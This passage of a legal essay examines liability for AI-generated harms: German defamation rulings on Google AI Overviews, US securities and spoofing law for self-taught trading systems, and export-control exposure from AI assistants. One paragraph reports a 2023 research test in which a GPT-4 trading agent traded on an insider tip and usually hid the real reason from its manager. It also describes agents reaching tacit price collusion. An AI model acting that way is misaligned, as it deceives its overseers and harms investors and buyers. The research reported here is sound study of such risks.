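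Ordinary search engines are in the café owner's position. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator must act only once it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The operator usually has no contact with whoever wrote the pages it lists, and a general duty to check those pages could put an end to search engines, which people need to make practical use of the web. In 2013, the same court had been a little stricter about autocomplete, in a case brought by a businessman whose name Google completed with "Scientology" and "fraud". It treated the suggestions as Google's own content, but still required Google to act only after learning of the problem.

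Google argued that its AI Overviews deserved the search engine rule. The Munich court disagreed and treated Google as a direct interferer:

- The overviews answered the question, arranged the material in their own way and gave advice.
- None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies.
- Google could compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone.
- People can find their way around the web without AI Overviews, because the ordinary links are still there.
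- The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

The missing connection is the most convincing of these reasons, because only Google could have been its source. But some of the claims, such as the repeated demands for payment, may have come from customer reviews, and the court held that Google had adopted these too by rewording them. On that reasoning, even a fairly accurate summary of a false web page could be Google's own statement.

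The judgment is less clear about a false answer that nobody has complained about yet. LG München I mentions that Google might have to check a particular statement only after receiving notice, but the publishers had given notice, so this did not affect the outcome. The court did, however, refuse to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

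### Readers who could have checked

Google argued that readers could see from the links that the information came from other websites, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly and had to check. The court answered that a statement does not become lawful because further research would disprove it. German press law already holds newspapers liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews also made sense by themselves and contained no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

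Google also relied on bad customer reviews. German law usually requires the person who makes a damaging factual claim to show that it is true, and the court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough. Most of the reviews were also about poor service rather than subscriptions that customers had taken out unknowingly.

The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. It gave this opinion little weight, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's conviction. The lack of a person behind the statement thus weakened Google's free speech argument in Munich, although it had helped OpenAI in *Walters*, where nobody had known the statement was false.

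### Where other German courts differ

German courts have reached decisions on AI-generated statements under several different laws.

| Court | Defendant | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 2025 | Google | Abuse of market power | Application dismissed |
| Hamburg, September 2025 | xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok | Reputation | Order to stop |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A clinic that used a chatbot | Misleading advertising | Order to stop; further appeal allowed |
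| Munich, May 2026 | Google | Reputation | **Order to stop, mostly granted** |
| Berlin, June 2026 | Google | Trade marks and unfair competition | Application dismissed |

Vetrugno's description of the first four as a "convergence" in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* is too strong. In the Hamburg case, Grok told a user on X that the campaign group Campact received much of its money from the federal government. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must prevent Grok from repeating the claim that taxpayers fund the group. LG Hamburg (2025) holds xAI responsible because it adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. But the ruling is weak support for a general rule, because the court decided without a hearing and xAI had submitted nothing on the facts.

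In Frankfurt, a group of doctors sued Google over an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. They lost, but PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges accepted that an objectively false overview could be an "unreasonable obstruction" of competitors. This kind of claim works only against companies with market power, so it would be of little use against a small chatbot maker.

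The defendant in the Hamm case was a deployer, a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot told a visitor that the clinic's two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training, and the clinic's website had never said otherwise. The clinic switched the chatbot off as soon as it received a warning letter, then had it reprogrammed, but would not sign an undertaking. The court still ordered the clinic to stop, and treated the repair as proof that the clinic controlled the chatbot. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

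The Berlin court came closest to contradicting Munich. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands. The court held in LG Berlin II (2026) that a reasonably attentive user sees AI Overviews as a new format for search results, and that Google does not determine their content. SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible, because the Berlin answers largely matched the search results and the trade mark question was narrower, namely whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication.

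The two courts reached compatible outcomes but disagreed about how much control Google has. The Munich judges thought only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges thought the answers depended on what other people had published. Google does not choose each sentence, but it can change the system that produces them, as the clinic's repair showed on a small scale. Control over the system seems to be the relevant kind for an order to stop.

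### What the order is worth

The publishers did not have to prove lost sales, and they got the order less than four months after the warning letter. To get damages for harm already done, they would generally have to prove intent or negligence, as in German copyright law. Any fine for breaching the order goes to the state.

Under the German rule, an American business such as Wolf River could have had the false statement stopped without proving fault, but it would still have had to show negligence to recover the value of its lost contracts.

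An interim order also carries a risk for the victim who applies for it. If the order turns out to have been unjustified from the start, German law makes the applicant compensate the other side, regardless of fault. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No ruling on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Can software obey an order to stop?

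Google told the court that there was no danger of repetition because the disputed texts no longer appeared. The court replied that Google had signed no undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. German courts generally apply such an order to any statement with the same core meaning, so rewording a statement does not avoid the order.

No filter will catch every version of the accusation. Suppose people search for the shop's name together with "scam" 50 times a day, and a false overview gets past Google's filter in one search out of a thousand. The accusation would then appear about 18 times a year, and at €250,000 each time, the fines could reach €4.5 million. But a German court can fine a company for breaching an order only if the company was at fault, so Google would probably avoid the fines if it had taken every reasonable step. Although the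 court can make the order without finding fault, in practice the order works like a duty of care for one particular accusation.

The easiest way to comply is to show no overview when a search contains the publisher's name. Readers lose less this way than when a chatbot refuses to write a name, since they still get the ordinary links. But many people search for a company's name and "scam" to find out whether to trust it. Dishonest companies could exploit this blocking, especially since Google would have to prove the accusations against them. Grünecker warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to "overly restrictive content moderation".

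The Hamm clinic's new filter suppressed the German word for a medical specialist, although the clinic's website had advertised doctors on its staff who really were specialists. A patient who asks about them may now get no useful answer.

The Munich ruling leaves Google better options than showing no overview. Google could attribute complaints to the reviewers who made them instead of presenting them as established facts. The newer overviews, which distinguished the shop from the dubious company, were also more useful to readers than no overview would have been. Over-blocking is a more serious concern for true accusations that Google cannot prove.

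### Damages without fault in England

English law used to go further than German law and award damages without fault. In *Hulton v. Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, seen in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said the character was fictional. A barrister with the same name sued, and friends testified that they thought the sketch was about him. The House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750.

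*Newstead v. London Express* (1940) is even closer to the AI cases. A newspaper correctly reported that a Camberwell man called Harold Newstead had gone to prison for bigamy. Another Harold Newstead from Camberwell could sue, although the jury awarded him only a farthing. Google's tool made the same kind of mistake when it attributed other companies' misconduct to the Munich publishers.

Parliament has since softened the rule. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher that had no reason to know it was making a false and defamatory statement about the claimant can offer a correction, an apology and compensation, and a claimant who refuses will generally lose. The Act also protects anyone other than a statement's author, editor or commercial publisher who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a problem. Since the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must also show serious harm to their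 reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss.

Whether Google could rely on reasonable care would depend, as in Munich, on whether the overview is Google's own statement. In 2009, an English judge held that Google had not published a search snippet linking a training company to the word "scam", because no human had been involved in producing it. That reasoning is harder to apply when an overview makes an accusation that appears on none of the pages Google found.

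The 2013 Act also has a defence for statements on matters of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. Google could say it believes this about AI Overviews in general. If a court required a belief about the particular statement, Google would have to show that someone there held that belief, even though nobody there had read the statement.

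## Securities fraud and market manipulation by software nobody told to cheat

Some American securities rules apply only to people who meant to deceive, others also apply to people who were only careless, and one makes a company pay for a false statement no matter how careful it was. The legal outcome of an AI accident therefore depends heavily on which rule applies. Two accidents, one in trading and one in a company filing, show the differences.

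In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) imagines a trading system whose only goal is profit. It has a Twitter account, news feeds and live prices for thousands of shares. Within months it makes money consistently, and its designer cannot tell how. It withdraws many of its orders, and it retweets news, some of it false, before and after it trades. Then a share it often trades crashes within seconds, the system profits, and investors sue.

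In the other accident, a company that makes hearing aids sells two million new shares at $20 each. An AI tool drafts part of the registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering shares to the public. The tool writes that sales grew by 31%, although the accounts show 13%. Nobody notices until after the offering. The company then publishes a correction, and the shares fall to $17.

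### Intent, carelessness or neither

Both the SEC and investors can use Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that it requires scienter. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that did not exist, and he let nobody else open his mail. The customers sued the firm's auditors, arguing that competent auditors would have discovered the mail rule and then the fraud. The Court held that carelessness was not enough because the statute behind Rule 10b-5 forbids "manipulative or deceptive" devices, which implies intent. It did not decide whether recklessness was enough. Appeals courts have since held that it is, but they generally define it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the defendant knew about or could hardly have missed.

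Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 is easier for the SEC to use. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), salesmen at a brokerage told customers that a lawn-care company would soon bring out a small car. The company had no such plans, and its lawyer told the salesmen's supervisor, who failed to stop them. The Court held that section 17(a)'s ban on schemes to defraud requires scienter, but that negligence is enough for the other two parts, which cover obtaining money through an untrue statement and business practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. Most courts do not let investors sue under section 17(a), so in practice only the government benefits from the lower standard.

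Section 11 of the same Act goes further and lets buyers of shares sue the company if a registration statement contains an important falsehood. The Supreme Court has called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, but the company has no such due-diligence defence.

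The hearing-aid company is therefore liable for the 31% figure, even though software wrote it. Buyers can claim up to $3 a share, or $6 million in all, minus any part of the share price's fall that the company proves had another cause. The directors also risk liability. In a 1968 case about a builder of bowling alleys, a New York judge held directors and underwriters liable because they had trusted management's answers without checking them against company records. The hearing-aid company's directors could have compared the growth figure with the accounts in minutes. The Act is more lenient about parts of a filing that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, but the expert must be a person who has consented in writing, so a drafting tool does not qualify.

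Suppose the false figure appears in an ordinary quarterly report, long after the company last sold new shares. The SEC can still penalise the company, because courts have held that a false periodic report breaks the law even without scienter. But section 11 no longer applies. Investors who bought on the stock exchange at an inflated price must in practice rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to show that someone lied or was reckless.

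| Rule | State of mind | Who can use it | Trading system | False growth figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | SEC and investors | Fails unless someone knew of the pattern or recklessly let it run | Fails unless someone knew or was reckless |
| Manipulation and spoofing | Intent, though recklessness can be enough in some fraud-based claims | Mainly regulators and prosecutors | Hard to prove | Does not apply |
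| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | SEC | Possible for its sales, but not its purchases | Likely to succeed in the share offering |
| Section 11, company | None | Buyers of the registered shares | Does not apply | **Liable** |
| Section 11, directors and underwriters | None, but reasonable investigation is a defence | Buyers of the registered shares | Does not apply | Liable unless they investigated |
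| False periodic report | None | SEC | Does not apply | Liable if the figure is in such a report |

### Finding a guilty mind inside the company

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 face another obstacle at the start of the case. A 1995 statute requires their complaint to state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court explained in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that the judge must compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones, and that the guilty one must be at least as compelling. This standard is far harder to meet than Starbuck's in Delaware, where he only had to show that he could possibly win. If a drafting tool wrote the false figure, the innocent explanation, that the tool made a mistake and nobody noticed, will often be the most plausible.

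The statute also generally stops investors from demanding documents until a judge has ruled on the complaint. The best evidence about an AI error is in the company's own records, which may show the prompt, the earlier drafts and who accepted the text. Investors therefore have to plead scienter before they can get the records they need to plead it. Their only other source of evidence may be a former employee who is willing to talk or an SEC investigation.

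Courts disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. The Fifth Circuit looks at the individual officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it. The Sixth Circuit also counts senior managers who recklessly ignored or tolerated the falsehood. The Second and Seventh Circuits accept that investors can sometimes plead a company's scienter without naming the individual who had it. When *Tellabs* returned to the Seventh Circuit, Judge Richard Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to know it was false must have approved the announcement.

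Posner's inference depends on a person having read the announcement. A company that lets software draft and publish its figures could reply that nobody read them. This reply should not help much for a claim as large as the one about General Motors, because publishing such a claim unread is an extreme departure from ordinary care. Publishing 31% instead of 13% looks more like plain negligence.

Combining what different employees knew is unlikely to help the investors either. A sales analyst may have known that growth was 13% while a junior lawyer knew that the filing reported 31%. Courts in securities cases have mostly refused to add two innocent people's knowledge together to make a fraud, and the rule in defamation law is similar.

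### When only the intention is unlawful

In market manipulation, the same order can be lawful or criminal depending on why the trader placed it, whereas a false growth figure is false regardless of intent. Spoofing is the clearest example. A trader who wants to sell places large buy orders to make demand look strong. When the price rises, the trader sells and cancels the buy orders before anyone can accept them. Honest traders also cancel orders often because prices move, so the federal statute for futures markets defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In share markets, the authorities use the general rules against fraud and manipulation.

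Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted under the spoofing statute. His software placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second. Bathaee points out that prosecutors had unusually good evidence because the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.

The designer of the self-taught system can truthfully say that he never told it to place decoy orders. If the system spoofs only occasionally, he can also point to hundreds of thousands of ordinary trades. His position weakens once he has watched it trade for a while. Bathaee suggests that a user who sees a system constantly placing and cancelling orders may suspect spoofing, and that a court might consider him wilfully blind or reckless if he then fails to monitor or limit it. Similarly, in the defamation cases, a company is in a worse position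 when its tool repeats a false answer that the company has already learned about.

Removing intent from the definition of spoofing would not work, because every cancelled order would then be an offence. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation instead treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. An EU regulator could therefore act against the self-taught system without proving that its designer intended anything beyond making a profit.

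### What trading software learns from a profit goal

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would learn to stop competing without being told to. In each round of their simulation, two programs learn the true value of a new share and place orders, while other simulated traders place random orders. A market maker, who sees only the total, sets the price. Each program's only reward is its own profit.

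The programs could gain from restraint because large orders push the price towards the share's true value. Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by $1. The paper's formulas for two traders then give these results, leaving out the random orders:

| Behaviour | Shares bought by each | Price rise | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | $8 | $1,600 |
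| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 300 | $6 | $1,800 |
| One holds back, the other does not | 300 and 450 | $7.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both do better by holding back, but each can do better still by letting the other hold back alone. Human cartels usually deal with this temptation by talking to each other. The programs could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which each program keeps a table of scores, one for every combination of market situation and order size. After each round it updates one score:

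new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α, set at 0.01, controls how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ, set at 0.95, controls how much future profit counts. The programs choose order sizes at random at first, then increasingly choose the size with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment, continuing each until the programs' strategies had not changed for a million rounds. This took 20 million to 50 billion rounds, depending on the experiment and session.

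In a wide range of settings, the programs earned more than competition would have allowed. When there was little random trading and enough investors ignored news about the share, the price showed whether both programs had traded cautiously. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price change and aggressively after a large one, so a program that abandoned caution soon earned less.

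When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a big order loses heavily through bad luck, the program gives it a low score and stops trying it, so it never gets the further results that would correct the score. A lucky win has a less lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and the score gradually falls to a realistic level. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

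Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself says that the programs had none. This is a good objection as a description of US law. Antitrust law punishes cartels for agreeing, and a trader who buys 300 shares when she could have bought 400 has not deceived anyone. Dou and colleagues say that current antitrust enforcement largely misses this behaviour. Even presuming the worst possible intent would therefore not be enough to establish liability, because there may be no unlawful act. People who sell to the programs still lose money, receiving $2 a share less in the example above than they would if the programs competed.

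The simulation is also much simpler than a stock exchange. The two programs learned by playing against each other for millions of rounds, whereas rival firms would presumably train their systems separately. The results show that a profit goal can be enough to produce this behaviour, but not how often it happens in real markets.

Language-model agents have done things in tests that are closer to ordinary cheating. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of the safety research group Apollo Research made GPT-4, now an old model, the trading agent of an imaginary firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about a secret merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It still traded on the tip in roughly three quarters of the runs, and it usually hid the real reason from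 its manager afterwards. In a 2024 study of product pricing, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that competing GPT-4 agents set prices above competitive levels, and that innocuous-looking changes to their instructions affected how far above.

These agents leave better evidence than the programs in the collusion experiment. The insider-trading agent wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and a firm can keep and read such records. If the records show an agent discussing an illegal tip and the firm does nothing, investors have a much better case for recklessness. But a model's written reasons can be incomplete or misleading, so a record with no sign of wrongdoing is only weak evidence that the agent acted legally.

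No US enforcement case appears to involve software that learned on its own to manipulate a market. In 2014, the SEC penalised Athena Capital Research over software that pushed closing prices with bursts of trades in the last seconds of the day, but Athena had designed it for that purpose. A closer case is that of the brokerage Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes in August 2012 while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

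The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule that requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have adequate risk controls. It did not accuse the firm of fraud. The same rule might cover a broker whose system learned to spoof, and the SEC would not have to prove anyone's intent. The rule does not directly govern a hedge fund that trades through a broker, and investors cannot use it to recover their losses.

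### Judging supervision instead of intent

Bathaee argues that opaque models defeat three kinds of intent test. Some rules ask whether the defendant wanted a particular effect, such as a distorted price, but the designer of a self-taught system may not know what it will do. Other rules ask for the reasons behind a decision. A bank that uses AI to value homes for mortgage-backed securities may be unable to give any, because nobody knows how the model reached its figures. A third kind uses intent to limit which claims can go forward. For example, people who bring a constitutional discrimination claim against a government must show that it meant to discriminate, which is hard if an opaque model made the decision.

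He also expects problems with causation, since courts often ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An investor whose own AI chose the shares may also be unable to show that a false statement influenced the choice. This is less of a problem for shares traded on an efficient market, where courts usually presume that investors relied on the price and that the price reflected public statements.

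His solution is a sliding scale that depends on how closely people supervise the system and how well they can understand it:

| | Transparent model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | The usual tests of intent and causation | Relying on a model that nobody understands is evidence about the user's intent |
| **Less supervision** | Negligence in supervising the system, as with an employee | The user or creator bears the risk |

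The trading system belongs in the bottom right corner, so its owner would be liable even if he could not have foreseen what it did. The hearing-aid company's drafting tool belongs in the top right if someone reviews its drafts, and liability would then depend on whether the reviewer was justified in relying on the tool. Firms would have a good reason to supervise their systems, because doing so would narrow their liability. Courts would have to make sure that the supervision was real, since an employee who approves 500 drafts an hour is not supervising the tool.

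Bathaee rejects general strict liability. He argues that it makes sense only if developers can predict the harm and take precautions or buy insurance, and that the risk of ruinous claims would keep small firms out of the market. His own scale, however, comes very close to strict liability where prediction is hardest. The better argument for that result is that an owner who cannot predict what a system will do can still decide whether to let it trade unsupervised.

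Transparency is less useful than the scale suggests. The programs in the collusion experiment are completely transparent, since each is a table of 46,500 scores (3,100 market situations times 15 order sizes) that anyone could print out. Ashton (2021) argues in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that courts could look inside an algorithm for foresight, which they can't do with a human defendant. But he adds that some self-learning programs may never explicitly predict the results of their actions, and Q-learning is one of these. A court could read all 46,500 scores without finding a plan to keep prices down, so it would learn more by asking whether anyone at the firm had looked at the trades.

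### The FAIRR Act

In December 2023, U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a different solution in Section 7 of the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, or FAIRR Act. It would treat anyone who "directly or indirectly" deploys an AI model, or causes its deployment, as having whatever state of mind the securities laws require, whether scienter or negligence, for everything the model does. Deployers would have a defence if they took "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written procedures designed to do so.

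In a footnote to *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech he gave as chair of the SEC, Gensler (2024) described section 7 of the bill as "essentially imposing strict liability". That is wrong, because the bill allows a defence of reasonable care and strict liability does not. The bill is closer to a negligence rule under which deployers apparently have to prove that they were careful.

But the bill imposes the penalty for fraud. If the hearing-aid company had no procedure for checking AI drafts, investors misled by its quarterly report could sue under Rule 10b-5 as if the company had lied to them. Read literally, the bill would also establish the wilfulness needed for a criminal conviction, though courts would be very unlikely to accept this from a prosecutor who had proved only carelessness. The bill also fits spoofing badly. If the law presumes that a firm placed its orders with bad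 intent, it becomes hard to tell a decoy from an order that the system cancelled because the price had moved. And the bill would not cover the two programs that learned to hold back, because presuming intent does not make cautious trading unlawful.

In the speech, Gensler supported the idea behind the bill's defence, though he did not endorse the bill itself. He borrowed three categories of harm from the law professor Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Programmable harm is harm that someone builds a system to cause, and it is plainly fraud. Liability for predictable harm depends on whether the deployer knowingly or recklessly disregarded a foreseeable risk, or acted unreasonably. He left unpredictable harm mostly to the courts, saying that the opportunities for deception at the time probably fell into the other two categories. He added that people who deploy a model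 that keeps learning should still test it, monitor it and put guardrails in place. The advice is sensible, but a deployer who unreasonably ignores it is only negligent. Negligence is enough for liability under parts of section 17(a), but under *Hochfelder* it is not enough for Rule 10b-5.

Jack Solowey, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticized the bill in an April 2024 article in The Regulatory Review, *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In his view, a brokerage with a compliance department can do this better than the maker of a general AI model, who would have to guard against every possible securities violation. Even an individual user, he argues, can usually get legal advice about one planned activity more cheaply. He expects that claimants would still pursue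 the AI maker because it has more money, and that the cost could bankrupt AI companies. Solowey also objects that the bill bypasses the intent requirement that the Supreme Court has read into private fraud claims.

Most of Solowey's argument is against holding tool-makers liable, but section 7 is mainly about deployers. A brokerage that deploys a model is the party he thinks can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He has some reason for concern, because "indirectly" could cover a tool-maker whose customers deploy its model. But the bill covers developers in a separate clause, which stops them from using contracts to avoid liability for design defects. His objection about intent is stronger. A person who fails to write a compliance manual has not deceived anyone, but the bill would let investors treat that failure as deception.

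The 2023 bill never left committee. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on 6 August 2026. According to the summary in PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, it would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on how brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities govern their AI. The rules would require testing, monitoring, human oversight and limits on use. The bill would also make clear that using AI does not excuse a violation. The summary does not mention a presumption of intent. Such rules would extend the SEC's approach in the Knight case, where the firm's fault lay in its controls.

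As of late 2026, the SEC appears to have adopted no special test of intent for AI, so *Hochfelder* and *Aaron* still apply. In June 2025, under Paul Atkins, it withdrew a rule proposed under his predecessor, Gensler, on conflicts of interest in software that predicts how investors will behave. Senator Mike Rounds's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act*, a 2025 bill, would let firms run approved AI experiments "without expectation of enforcement actions".

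## Export control: strict civil penalties and knowledge-based crimes in one system

Under US export regulations, a company can face civil penalties for a disclosure that nobody there knew about, and a person who deliberately makes an illegal disclosure can go to prison. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations, which mainly cover commercial products with possible military uses. They control information as well as goods, so an employee can violate them by typing controlled information into a chatbot.

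Suppose an engineer in Ohio works for a company that makes jet engines for airliners. Each turbine blade is cast as a single crystal of metal, which helps it withstand higher temperatures, and too many blades have been coming out flawed. She pastes the confidential casting instructions into a cloud-based AI assistant and asks what to change. The assistant runs on a server in Ireland and has a memory that her whole team shares. Two weeks later, it uses her instructions to answer a question from a Brazilian colleague at the next desk. She didn't know that the server was abroad or that the memory was shared.

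### When a prompt becomes an export

Most of what engineers type into an assistant needs no export licence. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, make, use or repair an item. Whether technology needs a licence depends mainly on whether it is on the Commerce Control List and where it is going. The list includes methods of making single-crystal turbine blades, and exporting those methods requires a licence for every country except Canada.

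BIS's *Part 734* defines an export to include transmission out of the United States "in any manner". The engineer's prompt therefore became an export when it reached Ireland, even if nobody there saw it. Sending it to a server in Ohio would not have been an export.

The export rules have an exclusion for encrypted data, but it doesn't suit AI assistants. The information must be unclassified and encrypted to a recognised standard, and the sender must not deliberately store it in one of a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The encryption must also be end-to-end, which means that the data stays unreadable between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party has the means to decrypt it. A company can use this exclusion to keep an encrypted backup in Ireland. An assistant, however, has to read the casting instructions to answer, so the provider's server decrypts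 them. The engine company could argue that the provider is the intended recipient, not a third party, but then it has sent readable technology to a recipient in Ireland, which is what the licence requirement is meant to control. The State Department's separate rules for military technical data contain a parallel exclusion (eCFR).

Giving the instructions to the Brazilian colleague in Ohio was also an export. Under the rule on "deemed exports", releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Foreign persons include people on temporary work visas, but not US citizens or green-card holders. A release can happen through a conversation, a written exchange or an inspection that reveals the technology. By that wording, the colleague received the technology when he read the answer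 on his screen, but a foreign technician who could open the file on the server and never does has not received it.

The regulations require a licence for "any act causing" a release, whether or not the person meant to cause it, so it doesn't matter that software wrote the answer. The rule for passwords and decryption keys is more lenient. The engineer would need a licence to give a foreign contractor her login only if she knew that doing so would lead to an unauthorised release.

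A company could try to avoid deemed exports by letting only US citizens use the assistant, but it would then risk a discrimination claim. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle government claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizen workers. It is safer to keep controlled files out of the shared memory, or to check who is asking before the assistant draws on them.

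### Three levels of fault

The engine company made two unlicensed exports without knowing it. The government can still impose civil penalties because civil liability is strict, but a criminal conviction would require proof of knowledge.

| | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty | The engine company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil violation | An export without the required licence | $374,474 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | **Liable for both exports** |
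| Civil rules that depend on knowledge | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | The same | Liable only for what it does after someone realises |
| Crime | Wilfulness | $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison | Very unlikely |

The penalty amounts come from BIS's *Penalties*. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could impose civil penalties under an earlier statute without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. The current statute, in the U.S. Code, uses the word "willfully" in its provision on crimes and allows civil penalties "for each violation".

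BIS can also bar a company from exporting at all. Other businesses are then prohibited from taking part in its export transactions. For a company that sells engines to foreign airlines, this could be far worse than a fine. A criminal conviction can lead to a ban of up to ten years.

The case of John Reece Roth is an example of criminal disclosure. Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was working on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave graduate students from China and Iran access to technical data and took some of it to China, despite a warning from the university's export officer. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the statute for military items, and he received a four-year sentence. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

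The Ohio engineer did not know that she was exporting anything, so she falls far short of this standard. She would be closer to it if she had pasted in the casting instructions after the company told her that the assistant ran in Ireland and that sending them there was illegal.

### What it means to "know"

The middle level applies to many transactions that would otherwise need no licence. Suppose a small firm sells vacuum pumps that it can ship freely to most countries. Under section 744.2, reproduced in *Title 15*, it needs a licence if it knows the buyer will use them in certain nuclear activities. The firm lets an AI sales assistant handle routine orders. A customer mentions in a long message that the pumps are for enriching uranium. The assistant confirms a delivery date, and no employee reads the exchange.

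BIS's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The blog Compliance & Enforcement calls the second "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. The definition is therefore broader than the Supreme Court's test of wilful blindness, which always requires deliberate steps to avoid learning.

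Even this definition requires someone to be aware of something. BIS's guidance treats what an employee knows as the firm's knowledge, but an AI sales assistant is not an employee, and no employee saw the word "uranium". BIS might still argue that the firm knew because the message was in its system. It once charged a company called Unisol with knowingly transferring cameras unlawfully, on the ground that another company had warned it. BIS did not address in the charging letter whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. But the charge was an accusation, and a court might well decide that an unread message is evidence of poor supervision and not of knowledge.

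BIS proposed, but did not adopt, a definition of knowledge that would have made the pump firm's position much worse. *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have added a "reasonable person" standard, replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not", and dropped the requirement that the disregarded facts be "known to the person". A firm could then have "known" of the uranium because a reasonable seller would have read the message. Like the FAIRR Act, the proposal would have turned a test of knowledge into something close to a test of care. In return, it offered a safe harbour.

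Exporters therefore rely on "red flags", which are signs that a product may be headed for a forbidden use or customer. BIS's standard examples include a buyer who won't say what the product is for, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter can generally believe what the customer says unless it sees a red flag, which it has to look into before shipping. If the explanation is unconvincing, the exporter has to hold the order or ask BIS.

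The guidance also tells firms not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from saying how they will use the product. A firm that instructed its AI assistant never to ask about end use would be doing the same. The pump firm's case is harder, because it may have bought the assistant only to save time. Its best protection is to have the assistant pass any message with a red flag to a person, who then knows about it and can stop the shipment.

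### How BIS treats honest mistakes

Strict liability would be very harsh if BIS always asked for the maximum penalty. If the engineer had pasted controlled instructions 40 times and BIS counted each prompt as a violation, the maximum would be about $15 million.

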